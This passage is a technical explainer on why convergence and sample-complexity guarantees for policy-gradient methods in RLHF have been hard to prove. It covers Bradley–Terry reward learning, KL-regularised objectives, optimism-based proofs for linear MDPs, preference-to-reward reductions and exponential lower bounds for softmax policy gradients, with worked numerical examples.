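# Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why guarantees have been hard to prove, and what recent theory has added

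## What policy gradients do in RLHF, and what a guarantee would say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used to train a model when nobody can write down a formula for what they want from it. People compare pieces of the model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained using the second model's scores as its reward. Researchers first applied RLHF to control problems and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. To train language models on the reward, developers have mostly used policy-gradient methods, which use the model's own output to estimate how to change its parameters to raise its expected reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names three as central: REINFORCE, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

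The mathematical theory of RLHF developed around algorithms other than policy gradients. As late as 2024, Du, Winnicki and colleagues observed in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* that most theoretical papers dealt either with "value-based" algorithms, which estimate how good each action is and derive the behaviour from those estimates, or with a fixed dataset of human judgements. ChatGPT's training matched neither description, so most of the proofs were not about the method used to train it.

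### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, using 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model with PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the language model based on the score.

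Most of the comparisons used responses from the model before PPO. During PPO, the last stage, the reward model therefore scored text from a policy that kept moving away from the one that had produced most of its training data.

Training recipes have since become longer, and Lambert describes RLHF as one stage among several. It often appears alongside a newer stage of reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Both stages use the same policy-gradient algorithms.

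### The decision problem

Theorists describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. For a thermostat, for example, the state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is close to the target temperature.

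An agent wants a high return, the sum of rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; some papers instead stop the sum after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s.

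For a language model most of this collapses into a single step.

| | General MDP | One-step form for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current situation | Prompt x |
| Action | One move | Whole response y |
| Transition | Random, often unknown | None |
| Return | Sum of rewards over time | r(x, y) |
| Value | Expected return from a state | Average reward of the policy's responses to x |
| Q-function | Expected return after an action | r(x, y) |
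| Advantage | Q minus value | Reward minus that average |

An analyst can also treat each token, the word or word fragment that a model emits at each step, as a separate action. The transitions are then trivial, since the next state is just the text so far plus the new token. Either way, there are no unknown dynamics to learn, but the problem is still hard because the number of possible responses is enormous and the reward is unknown. Theorems about general MDPs address a harder problem, in which the dynamics may also be unknown, and they cover cases that the one-step form leaves out, such as a conversation in which the user's next message depends on the model's last one.

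### One step of REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy gradient. In the one-step setting, with J for expected reward, its gradient is

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ],

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from the current policy. The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the reward sets how far to go. The formula rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the derivative of an average into another average, which sampling can estimate. In a longer MDP the transition probabilities drop out, because they do not depend on the policy's parameters, and so the method needs no model of the environment.

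Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The policy has a score for each, θ_A and θ_B, and uses the softmax rule to give A the probability exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)). In this example, that probability is currently 0.2.

- If the policy draws A, then ∇log π(A) is (0.8, −0.8), and multiplying by the reward of 1 leaves it unchanged.
- If the policy draws B, the reward is 0 and so is the update.

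The policy samples A with probability 0.20, so the expected gradient is 0.16 for θ_A and −0.16 for θ_B. A step of size 1 along this gradient raises the probability of A to about 0.256.

Each draw gives an update that is either far too large or zero. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Subtracting the average reward, 0.2, changes the two possible updates to θ_A to 0.64 and 0.04. Their mean is still 0.16, but their variance falls from about 0.10 to 0.06. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the state never changes the expected gradient. If the baseline is the state's value, the multiplier becomes the advantage.

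PPO and GRPO keep this core. PPO trains a second network to estimate values, and takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. The policy changes after the first step, so PPO weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20 per cent, a good response that started at probability 0.20 provides no incentive to raise its probability further once it passes 0.24. GRPO drops the value network and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt.

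### Where the reward comes from

The calculation above took the rewards as given. In RLHF they come from comparisons, nearly always by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), where σ is the logistic function. If the reward model scores a winner 0.5 and the loser 1.5, it assigns the actual choice a probability of 27 per cent. The loss is then 1.31, and the update raises the winner's score relative to the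 loser's. When people compare whole trajectories in an MDP, the sum of rewards along each trajectory replaces r(x, y).

Comparisons cannot fully determine rewards, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction. This is harmless, since it does not change which policy is best. Large gaps between rewards are a bigger problem, because the logistic curve is about a hundred times flatter at a gap of 6 than at 0. Telling a gap of 6 from a gap of 7 therefore takes very many comparisons, and error bounds get worse as the range of rewards widens.

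Perfectly consistent labellers would be less informative than ones who sometimes make mistakes. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if people always chose the better option, however small the difference, their choices might not determine the best policy, because they would reveal only the order of outcomes. The order of three outcomes, for example, doesn't show whether the middle one is better than a coin flip between the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse option more often when the difference in reward is smaller, so the frequency of these "mistakes" shows how large the difference is. The model is still an assumption, and no reward function fits people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

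### The pull towards the reference policy

Developers rarely maximise the learned reward alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and is zero only when the two policies agree. The coefficient β weights the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) justifies the penalty mainly on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those. It also gives preserving variety as a reason. Not all current training includes the penalty, and Lambert notes that many reasoning-focused versions of the code switch it off.

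This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, takes one line. Up to a term that the policy cannot affect, the objective equals −β times the divergence between π and the distribution on the right, so its maximum is where the two coincide. In the example, with a reference policy that gives A probability 0.2, the solution gives A 0.40 at β = 1, 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1.

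An algorithm is still needed because the formula for the optimal policy includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation for a language model. The formula also doesn't show how many gradient steps it takes to reach that policy.

An algorithm can solve the penalised problem exactly and still be far from the highest reward, so it matters whether a theorem guarantees a solution to that problem or a reward close to the highest. In this example, the exact solution at β = 1 picks the worse response 60 per cent of the time. The solution comes within 0.01 of the highest reward only when β is below about 0.17.

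### The parts of a guarantee

Under a typical guarantee, after a stated amount of work, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure, which is needed because an unlucky run of samples can mislead any algorithm.

The work an algorithm requires can be measured in several ways. Wang and colleagues separate sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment, from query complexity, the number of times the algorithm asks a person. The difference is large in practice because a model can generate and score text without human labellers. A third measure is the number of gradient steps, since two algorithms can use the same data and take very different amounts of time to converge.

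Theorists call an algorithm efficient when these numbers grow polynomially in quantities such as 1/ε and the horizon. If they grow as 1/ε², halving the permitted error ε quadruples them. If they grow exponentially, the theorem may be correct but useless in practice. A proof that an algorithm eventually converges, without a rate, is weaker still.

Some papers instead bound regret, the total shortfall over all the episodes played while learning. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Human-in-the-loop* that their algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

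Language models are trained from a pretrained base model that is already capable, so a useful bound should also improve when the base model does. It could do so, for instance, through the base model's response coverage, which reflects how readily the model already produces a best answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out that most existing guarantees for policy optimisation either assume that training starts from the uniform policy or cannot rule out poor results from a good base model.

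### Three sources of difficulty

The two-response example can show why guarantees of this kind are hard to get. Suppose A now starts at probability 0.001 instead of 0.2.

Statistical difficulty is how much data the algorithm needs. About 90 per cent of the time, a batch of 100 responses contains no A, so every reward is zero and so is the gradient estimate. It takes about 3,000 responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing A at least once. Policy gradients are especially exposed to this problem because they collect data with the policy they are trying to improve, which gives them little information about responses that policy rarely produces.

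Optimisation is still difficult when the algorithm has the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. With steps of size 1, A passes a probability of one half on the fourth step if it starts at 0.2, but needs more than 500 steps if it starts at 0.001. Expected reward, plotted against the difference between the two scores, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so a small gradient may mean that the policy is close to the best or close to the worst. Because the curve is not concave, the standard convergence proofs for concave objectives do not apply.

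Even unlimited sampling and unlimited steps would not remove the error in the learned reward. If the reward model were wrong by at most e on every response, the policy that maximised it would lose at most 2e in true reward, so a small e would do little harm. But a reward model is accurate only on average, over the kind of responses that people compared. The example can be extended with a third response, C, whose true reward is 0 but which the reward model scores at 2 because no labeller ever saw anything like it. If the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.79 and 0.01, it earns a true reward of 0.2. At β = 0.5, the exact solution of the penalised problem earns 0.53. At β = 0.2, the solution scores higher on the learned reward, but it puts 88 per cent of its probability on C and earns a true reward of only 0.12, less than the reference policy earned before any training.

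Theorems often address only one or two of these three problems. An analysis that assumes exact gradients avoids the statistical problem, and one that assumes a known reward avoids the problem of reward estimation. Du and colleagues address all three, and their error bound has separate terms for policy optimisation, sampling and reward estimation.

### What "value-based" covers

The label "value-based" is imprecise. Du and colleagues contrast their approach with that of other groups, including Chen and colleagues, who call their own algorithm model-based. It keeps a set of plausible transition rules and a set of plausible preference functions, and plans using both. Chen and colleagues explain that they cannot estimate values in the usual way because the rewards are hidden and comparisons determine them only up to a shift. The method of Wang and colleagues keeps a set of plausible reward functions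 and passes reward labels to a separate reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Dueling RL* (2021) bounds its algorithm's regret by the uncertainty that remains under an estimated transition model.

These methods all estimate something about the world, track how wrong the estimate could be, and compute a policy from the estimate. They often do this optimistically, by acting on the highest value consistent with the data. Policy-gradient methods don't track this uncertainty unless someone adds a way to do so. The contrast with policy gradients is useful when "value-based" is meant in the looser sense.

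## How value-based proofs work, and how they were extended to human comparisons

Most proofs for value-based algorithms rely on optimism, which means choosing the action with the highest value consistent with the data so far. If the action is as good as estimated, the algorithm loses nothing. Otherwise, it collects data where its estimate was too high, which improves the estimate. The proof then has to show that such overestimates cannot continue for long.

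### Optimism step by step

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, carried out this argument for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a known function φ(s, a) maps each state-action pair to d numbers, called features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The Q-function of every policy is then linear in them too, so the algorithm has only d weights to learn at each step of an episode, however many states there are.

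Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step it does the following:

1. **Fit the values.** For every past episode, it adds the reward received at this step to the highest estimated value available in the state that came next. It then uses least squares to find the weights that best predict these totals from the features.
2. **Add a confidence width.** It raises each estimate by c·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past visits at this step. It caps the result at H, the highest possible return.

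During the episode, it takes the action with the highest resulting figure in each state.

The quantity φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is roughly one divided by the number of past observations in the direction φ. The width, which serves as an exploration bonus, therefore shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number, as the error of an average does.

If c is large enough, then with high probability the width exceeds the error of the fit and the estimates never fall below the true optimal values. Jin and colleagues prove this by induction. At the last step there is no future to estimate, so the width covers the whole error. At any earlier step, the totals include next-step estimates that are already at least as high as the true values, and the width covers the remaining error. Because those next-step estimates come from the same data as the fit, the error bound has to hold for every value function the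 algorithm could produce, which raises c to about dH.

An episode's regret is the optimal value minus the value of the policy played. The algorithm's estimate is at least the optimal value, so the regret is at most the estimate minus the value of the policy played. This bound no longer involves the optimal policy, only the states and actions the algorithm visited. Each visit contributes at most twice its width, plus noise that averages to zero, so total regret is at most about twice the sum of the widths.

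### The elliptical potential lemma

The sum of the widths is the last thing to bound, and the elliptical potential lemma does it. Take any K feature vectors of length at most 1, and let Λₖ be the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the first k of them. Then

Σ φₖᵀ Λₖ₋₁⁻¹ φₖ ≤ 2 log det Λ_K ≤ 2d log(1 + K).

The proof tracks the determinant of Λ. Each new vector multiplies it by 1 + φₖᵀΛₖ₋₁⁻¹φₖ, so every observation with a large width makes the determinant grow a lot. But the determinant cannot exceed (1 + K)ᵈ, so there cannot be many such observations.

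With one-hot features, the lemma reduces to counting visits. Each of the d state–action pairs has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are one plus the number of visits to each pair, so successive visits to the same pair contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 10 pairs and 100 visits to each, the 1,000 terms add up to about 52, within the lemma's bound of 138. The widths, before multiplying by c, are the square roots of these terms. They average 0.19 over those 1,000 visits and would average 0.02 over 100,000.

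With general features, an observation also narrows the widths of similar states and actions, so the bound depends on the number of features, d, rather than the number of states. A related lemma in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) limits the number of large widths to the order of d.

Jin and colleagues obtain regret of order √(d³H³T) over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. About d³H⁴/ε² samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. The guarantee weakens gradually as the rewards and transitions depart from being linear in the features. If they are within ζ of linear, an error of order ζdH² may remain however much data the algorithm collects.

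The lemma predates this use. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, describe it as a key component of regret analysis for linear bandits, which are single-step decision problems. More recently, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) applies it at the same point in a proof.

### What the argument avoids

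A value-based algorithm can refit its values on every past episode, because a transition from state s to state s′ under action a shows how the environment behaves whichever policy chose a. A policy gradient, however, is an average over the current policy's behaviour, and samples from earlier policies estimate a different average. PPO's probability ratios correct for this only while the current policy is close to the one that collected the data.

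The proof also doesn't rely on gradient ascent, because least squares has an exact solution and the policy chooses whichever action maximises a formula. The proof therefore holds even though expected reward is a non-concave function of a policy's parameters.

In the two-response example from the previous section, a policy gradient needed about 3,000 samples to be reasonably sure of seeing the rare response A once. An optimistic algorithm with one-hot features starts by giving A and B the same bonus. If it tries B and earns nothing, B's bonus shrinks while A's stays the same, so, ignoring the cap, it tries A next.

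This advantage doesn't carry over directly to language models. With one-hot features, d is the number of possible responses, and the bound grows with d. The algorithm needs features that let it learn about one response from another, and the reward must be linear in those features.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The proofs above assume that the algorithm observes rewards, but Wang and colleagues show that in many cases it doesn't have to. They leave the reinforcement-learning algorithm unchanged and put an interface between it and the human labellers. The interface supplies reward labels on demand.

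The interface first runs a random policy once to get a fixed trajectory τ₀ for comparison. It also keeps a set of every reward function that fits the human answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the functions in the set nearly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀. If they do, it returns the value from any one of them without collecting new comparisons. If they don't, it collects many human comparisons of τ with τ₀, converts the share that favor τ into a reward difference, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

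The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The true reward function belongs to a class that the analyst has specified.
- The curve that links reward differences to choice probabilities is known, and its slope is at least some α > 0 over the possible range of differences. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this when rewards are bounded.
- The reinforcement-learning algorithm is robust: it still finds a policy within ε of the best, from the same number of samples, when every reward is wrong by up to some tolerance g(ε).

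Under these assumptions, the combined system needs exactly as many interactions with the environment as the original algorithm did with true rewards. It also needs about

d_R² / (α² g(ε)²)

comparisons, up to logarithms. Here d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class, a measure of how many times a function in the class can fit all the earlier data and still be wrong about the next input. For linear rewards it is about the number of features. In this proof it does the job that the elliptical potential lemma does for linear values.

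The formula multiplies the number of times the interface consults people by the number of comparisons it needs each time. The interface consults people only when two surviving reward functions disagree about τ, so at least one of them fits the past data but is wrong about τ. By the definition of eluder dimension, this can happen at most d_R times. Each time, about d_R/(α²g(ε)²) repeated comparisons are enough to estimate the reward difference accurately. The true reward function then stays in the set with high probability, every label is within the tolerance, and the robust algorithm's guarantee applies.

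The assumption that the link curve is known matters because different curves can fit the same preferences but rank gambles differently. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, in which people prefer the best to the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle one to the worst 80 per cent, and the best to the worst 90.3 per cent. A logistic curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst otherwise is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic curve but slightly better under the other. More comparisons of these three outcomes would not show which ranking is right. (The paper swaps the gamble's two probabilities, which would make the middle outcome better under both curves.)

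### How many comparisons that is

The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is, and not directly on how long the algorithm trains, which is an advantage over asking people about every trajectory. The interface also doesn't require learning the whole reward function in advance, which is what OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues point out that without a good existing dataset, collecting the data for that would be an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. With the interface, the algorithm's exploration determines which trajectories need labels.

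The bound can still require many comparisons. For a small MDP with S states and A actions, where people compare single state–action pairs, Wang and colleagues obtain about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 100 state–action pairs, a horizon of 10 and α = 0.2, that is about 250 comparisons per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The slope α is a bigger concern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the factor 1/α² is about 26 if reward differences never exceed 1, about 23,000 if they can reach 5, and nearly 500 million if they can reach 10. When people compare whole trajectories, the largest possible difference grows with the horizon, so the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues list this as an open problem and conjecture that the slope that matters is the one near the relevant comparisons.

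The fixed trajectory τ₀ may be part of the problem. It comes from a random policy, so a good trajectory will beat it almost every time, and the answers then give little information about how good that trajectory is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, make a similar criticism of language-model algorithms that compare new responses with ones from a weak reference policy. They instead update the policy that supplies the comparison responses during training.

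### Whether a policy gradient would fit

The interface does not require a value-based algorithm, and in one respect REINFORCE suits it better than the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. People who compare whole trajectories reveal only differences in total reward. REINFORCE can learn from the total alone, while the algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs a reward at every step.

A policy-gradient algorithm would have to tolerate small errors in the reward and have a proven bound C on the number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best policy.

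Any algorithm with such a bound can be made tolerant of small reward errors. Wang and colleagues replace each reward with a random draw of either 2H or −2H, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. An error of 1/C in a reward shifts these probabilities so slightly that even C draws together look much the same as before, and the algorithm's chance of failure at most triples. However, with g(ε) = 1/C, the number of comparisons grows with C², so an algorithm whose sample bound grows as 1/ε² would need comparisons growing as 1/ε⁴. Directly analyzing how reward errors affect a particular algorithm can give a much better bound, and Du and colleagues do this for a policy gradient with added exploration.

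The sample bound is the harder condition to meet. The theorem only transfers a guarantee the algorithm already has, and a policy-gradient method that rarely samples good behaviour may have no useful guarantee even when it is given the true reward.

This is the strongest argument that human preferences add little difficulty to reinforcement learning. If the reward differences are moderate and the reward class is simple enough, comparisons can replace rewards with polynomial overhead. Most of the difficulty in analysing policy gradients with human feedback would then come from the policy gradients themselves.

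### Preferences that no reward function fits

Wang and colleagues also treat preferences that form a cycle, for which there may be no best policy in the usual sense. They instead look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that people prefer at least half the time when comparing it with any other policy. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with equal strength, the von Neumann winner picks each a third of the time.

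Finding this policy amounts to finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player acts in its own copy of the MDP, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its trajectory to the other player's. If people judge only the final state, such as whether a kitchen ends up clean, the two players can learn separately, each using an existing algorithm for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes.

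For small MDPs, this takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes and the same number of comparisons, since every round needs a human answer. For linear MDPs, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 128. Dropping the reward function is therefore possible in theory, but the known bounds are large outside small problems.

### Other algorithms built on confidence sets

*Dueling RL*, one of the earlier papers, assumes that a trajectory's reward is linear in known features of the trajectory. In 2022, Chen and colleagues published the first algorithm with a guarantee for general function classes. It uses value-targeted regression, which fits the transition model according to how well it predicts values, and plans optimistically. Their lower bound shows that the algorithm is close to optimal in the linear case.

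With a fixed dataset, optimism would be a mistake because the algorithm can't collect new data to check its overestimates. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore plans pessimistically over a set of reward functions. The set contains every reward function that makes the recorded choices nearly as likely as possible, and the paper proves that the true one is probably among them.

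Work on general function classes has continued. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a general regret bound for feedback from several imperfect sources and derives the linear case from it. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) replaces the linear assumption, which it calls restrictive, with a more flexible kernel-based one.

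Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that earlier bounds on reward error depend on the complexity of the reward class or on the true parameters. Neither is known for a neural reward model, so these bounds may be impossible to evaluate. They instead derive a bound from the data and the learned parameters. However, their theorem requires the comparisons to carry information about every direction in parameter space, which is impossible when a reward model has more parameters than comparisons, as is normal for language models.

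### What large networks make impossible to compute

The standard objection to this family of algorithms is that many of them cannot run on a large language model. In their 2025 paper on reward scale, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the earlier work's use of explicit confidence sets and bonuses designed for linear models.

For a linear model, the confidence width can be computed from a formula, but the formula uses a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. If every parameter of a billion-parameter network counted as a feature, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. Jin and colleagues' algorithm also maximises over actions, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions. If each action is a 100-token response drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible actions.

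With a neural reward model, it is difficult even for the interface to check whether the surviving reward functions agree about a trajectory. It has to search all the parameter settings that fit the data for the two that disagree most. No formula gives the answer, and an ordinary gradient search might miss the worst disagreement. Optimistic planning is harder still, because it searches for the best combination of policy, reward function and transition model, and evaluating just one pair of reward function and transition model requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

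Some of these algorithms are impractical even without neural networks. Wang and colleagues describe the 2022 algorithm of Chen and colleagues as computationally inefficient even for MDPs small enough to write out as a table, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* makes the same criticism of earlier tabular work in general. Wang and colleagues' own tabular method is efficient when people compare single state–action pairs, but for comparisons of whole trajectories they use optimistic planning.

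Randomisation removes part of the problem, because an algorithm can add noise to its estimate and act on the result instead of searching for the most favourable estimate. The noise sometimes leads it to try actions it knows little about. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), by Wu and Sun, used this idea in the first computationally efficient algorithm for preferences in linear MDPs. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) applies a related approach to general function classes.

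The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also explores by randomisation, and it chooses batches of comparisons by how much they will reveal about the reward. Its guarantees assume a reinforcement learning oracle, a subroutine that can find a good policy for any reward it is given. For a language model, that subroutine would in practice be PPO or another policy-gradient method, so the guarantees would depend on a proof that the method finds a good policy.

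## Plain policy gradient where good behaviour is rarely sampled

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that gradient ascent on a softmax policy eventually reaches the best policy in a general finite MDP. Most of its results assume access to the true reward and the exact gradient, which leaves only the difficulty of optimisation. Rarely visited states are still a problem in this setting, because the exact gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it.

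### Where the mismatch arises

The analysis starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It expresses the gap between two policies in terms of advantages. Let d^π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less according to the discount γ. If π* is the best policy and π is the current one, then

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s, a) ],

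where the states s come from the best policy's visits, d^π*, and the actions a come from π*.

We prove the lemma by summing the current policy's discounted advantages along a trajectory of the best policy. On average, each advantage equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the present one. The values cancel between consecutive steps, which leaves the best policy's return minus V^π(s₀).

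The gradient contains the same advantages with different weights. For a softmax policy with a separate score θ(s, a) for every state and action,

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d^π(s) · π(a|s) · A^π(s, a).

The possible improvement therefore depends on the states that the best policy visits, but the gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. If the current policy hardly ever reaches a state, even a large advantage there barely affects the gradient.

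Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound. They let training episodes start from a distribution μ, which may differ from the starting states that matter in the end, and they first treat the action probabilities themselves as the parameters. Let G be the largest first-order gain available, meaning the highest rate at which the value rises as the policy moves towards any other policy. Then

V* − V^π ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · D · G, where D is the largest value of d^π*(s)/μ(s) over all states.

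D, the distribution mismatch coefficient, enters when the proof replaces the best policy's visits with the current policy's visits, multiplied by the largest ratio between the two. The current policy starts in each state s with probability μ(s), so it spends at least a share (1 − γ)μ(s) of its time there, which gives the version with μ.

When D is finite, any policy with G = 0 is optimal, so the objective has no bad local optima even though it is not concave. But if D is a million, G has to be a million times smaller than when D is 1 to guarantee the same gap. If training never starts in some state that the best policy visits, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

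The same coefficient appears in the number of steps. With S states and A actions, gradient ascent on the probabilities finds a policy within ε of the best after about

64γSA · D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

steps. For 100 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.9, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. The formula is polynomial, but it is only an upper bound and it is far too large to be useful as a forecast.

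When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the states are prompts. The policy doesn't influence which prompts it gets, so there is no mismatch between the states it visits and those an optimal policy would visit. The gradient can still be tiny for a good response that the model rarely writes, because the softmax gradient includes the factor π(a|s). If each token counts as an action, the states include partial responses, which depend on the policy, so the mismatch returns.

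### A chain of twenty choices

Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each from four actions, to earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode. A uniform policy succeeds with probability 4⁻²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Every gradient estimate is zero until the agent first earns the reward, and the chance of that happening within a billion episodes is about 0.1 per cent.

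The exact gradient is hardly more useful. Its components for correct actions are positive, but each has the probability of completing the whole chain as a factor, so each is below 10⁻¹². With a softmax policy and steps of size 1, gradient ascent would need about 76 billion steps to make success likely.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a formal version for a chain with H + 2 states and a discount of H/(H + 1), again with the probabilities as parameters. If every action has positive probability and the correct one has probability below 1/4 in every state, then:

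- the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4);
- the same bound holds for all higher derivatives up to order H/(40 log 2H) − 1;
- the policy's value is nevertheless at least (H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H below the best.

The higher derivatives matter because some optimisation methods use the objective's curvature to escape flat regions. Here the curvature is tiny too. However, the proposition is about long chains. With natural logarithms, it covers the gradient itself only when H is at least about 560, where the bound on the gradient's size is roughly 10⁻⁶⁷. The figures for 20 choices come from direct calculation instead.

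Choosing a better fixed initial policy would not solve the problem in general. With four actions, any policy gives at least one action a probability of 1/4 or less in each state, and there is a chain in which these unlikely actions are the correct ones.

The result limits policy gradients but not reinforcement learning in general. Agarwal and colleagues point out that older exploration algorithms, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples. These algorithms deliberately visit states on which they have little data, much like the optimistic algorithms in the previous section.

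A broader starting distribution also helps. If each episode starts at one of the 20 positions, chosen at random, even the uniform policy earns the reward about once in 60 episodes, mostly from positions near the end. The policy can learn the last choice first and work backwards. This requires being able to start an episode at any position. A developer can start a language model from any partial response, but still has to know which partial responses are worth starting from.

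A capable initial policy can make exploration unnecessary. A policy that already makes each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time completes the chain in 12 per cent of attempts, so rewards are frequent. Developers rely on this when they start from a pretrained model, although training can later reduce the probability of good responses the model used to produce.

### Exponential time from a broad start

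For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence when every state has a positive probability of being the starting state and the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8. They give no rate but conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow.

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this. The algorithm in the paper uses the exact gradient, begins with a uniform policy, and starts each episode in a state chosen uniformly at random. The mismatch coefficient is then at most the number of states, so poor coverage cannot explain the slow convergence.

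They build an MDP around a chain whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). In each main state s, the agent has three options:

- **Stop:** collect a reward of about 0.5 and end the episode.
- **Continue:** receive nothing now and move towards state s − 1. This is the best action and is worth nearly 1, but only if the policy also acts well further along.
- **Gamble:** collect about 0.5 and usually end the episode, with a small chance of moving towards state s − 2 instead.

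At first the policy acts badly further along the chain, so continuing looks worse than stopping, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of continuing. Once the policy has improved in state s − 2, gambling becomes slightly better than stopping, so gradient ascent raises its probability and keeps lowering that of continuing. By the time the policy has improved in state s − 1 and continuing is the best choice, the probability of continuing is tiny. The softmax gradient contains that probability as a factor, so it grows back very slowly.

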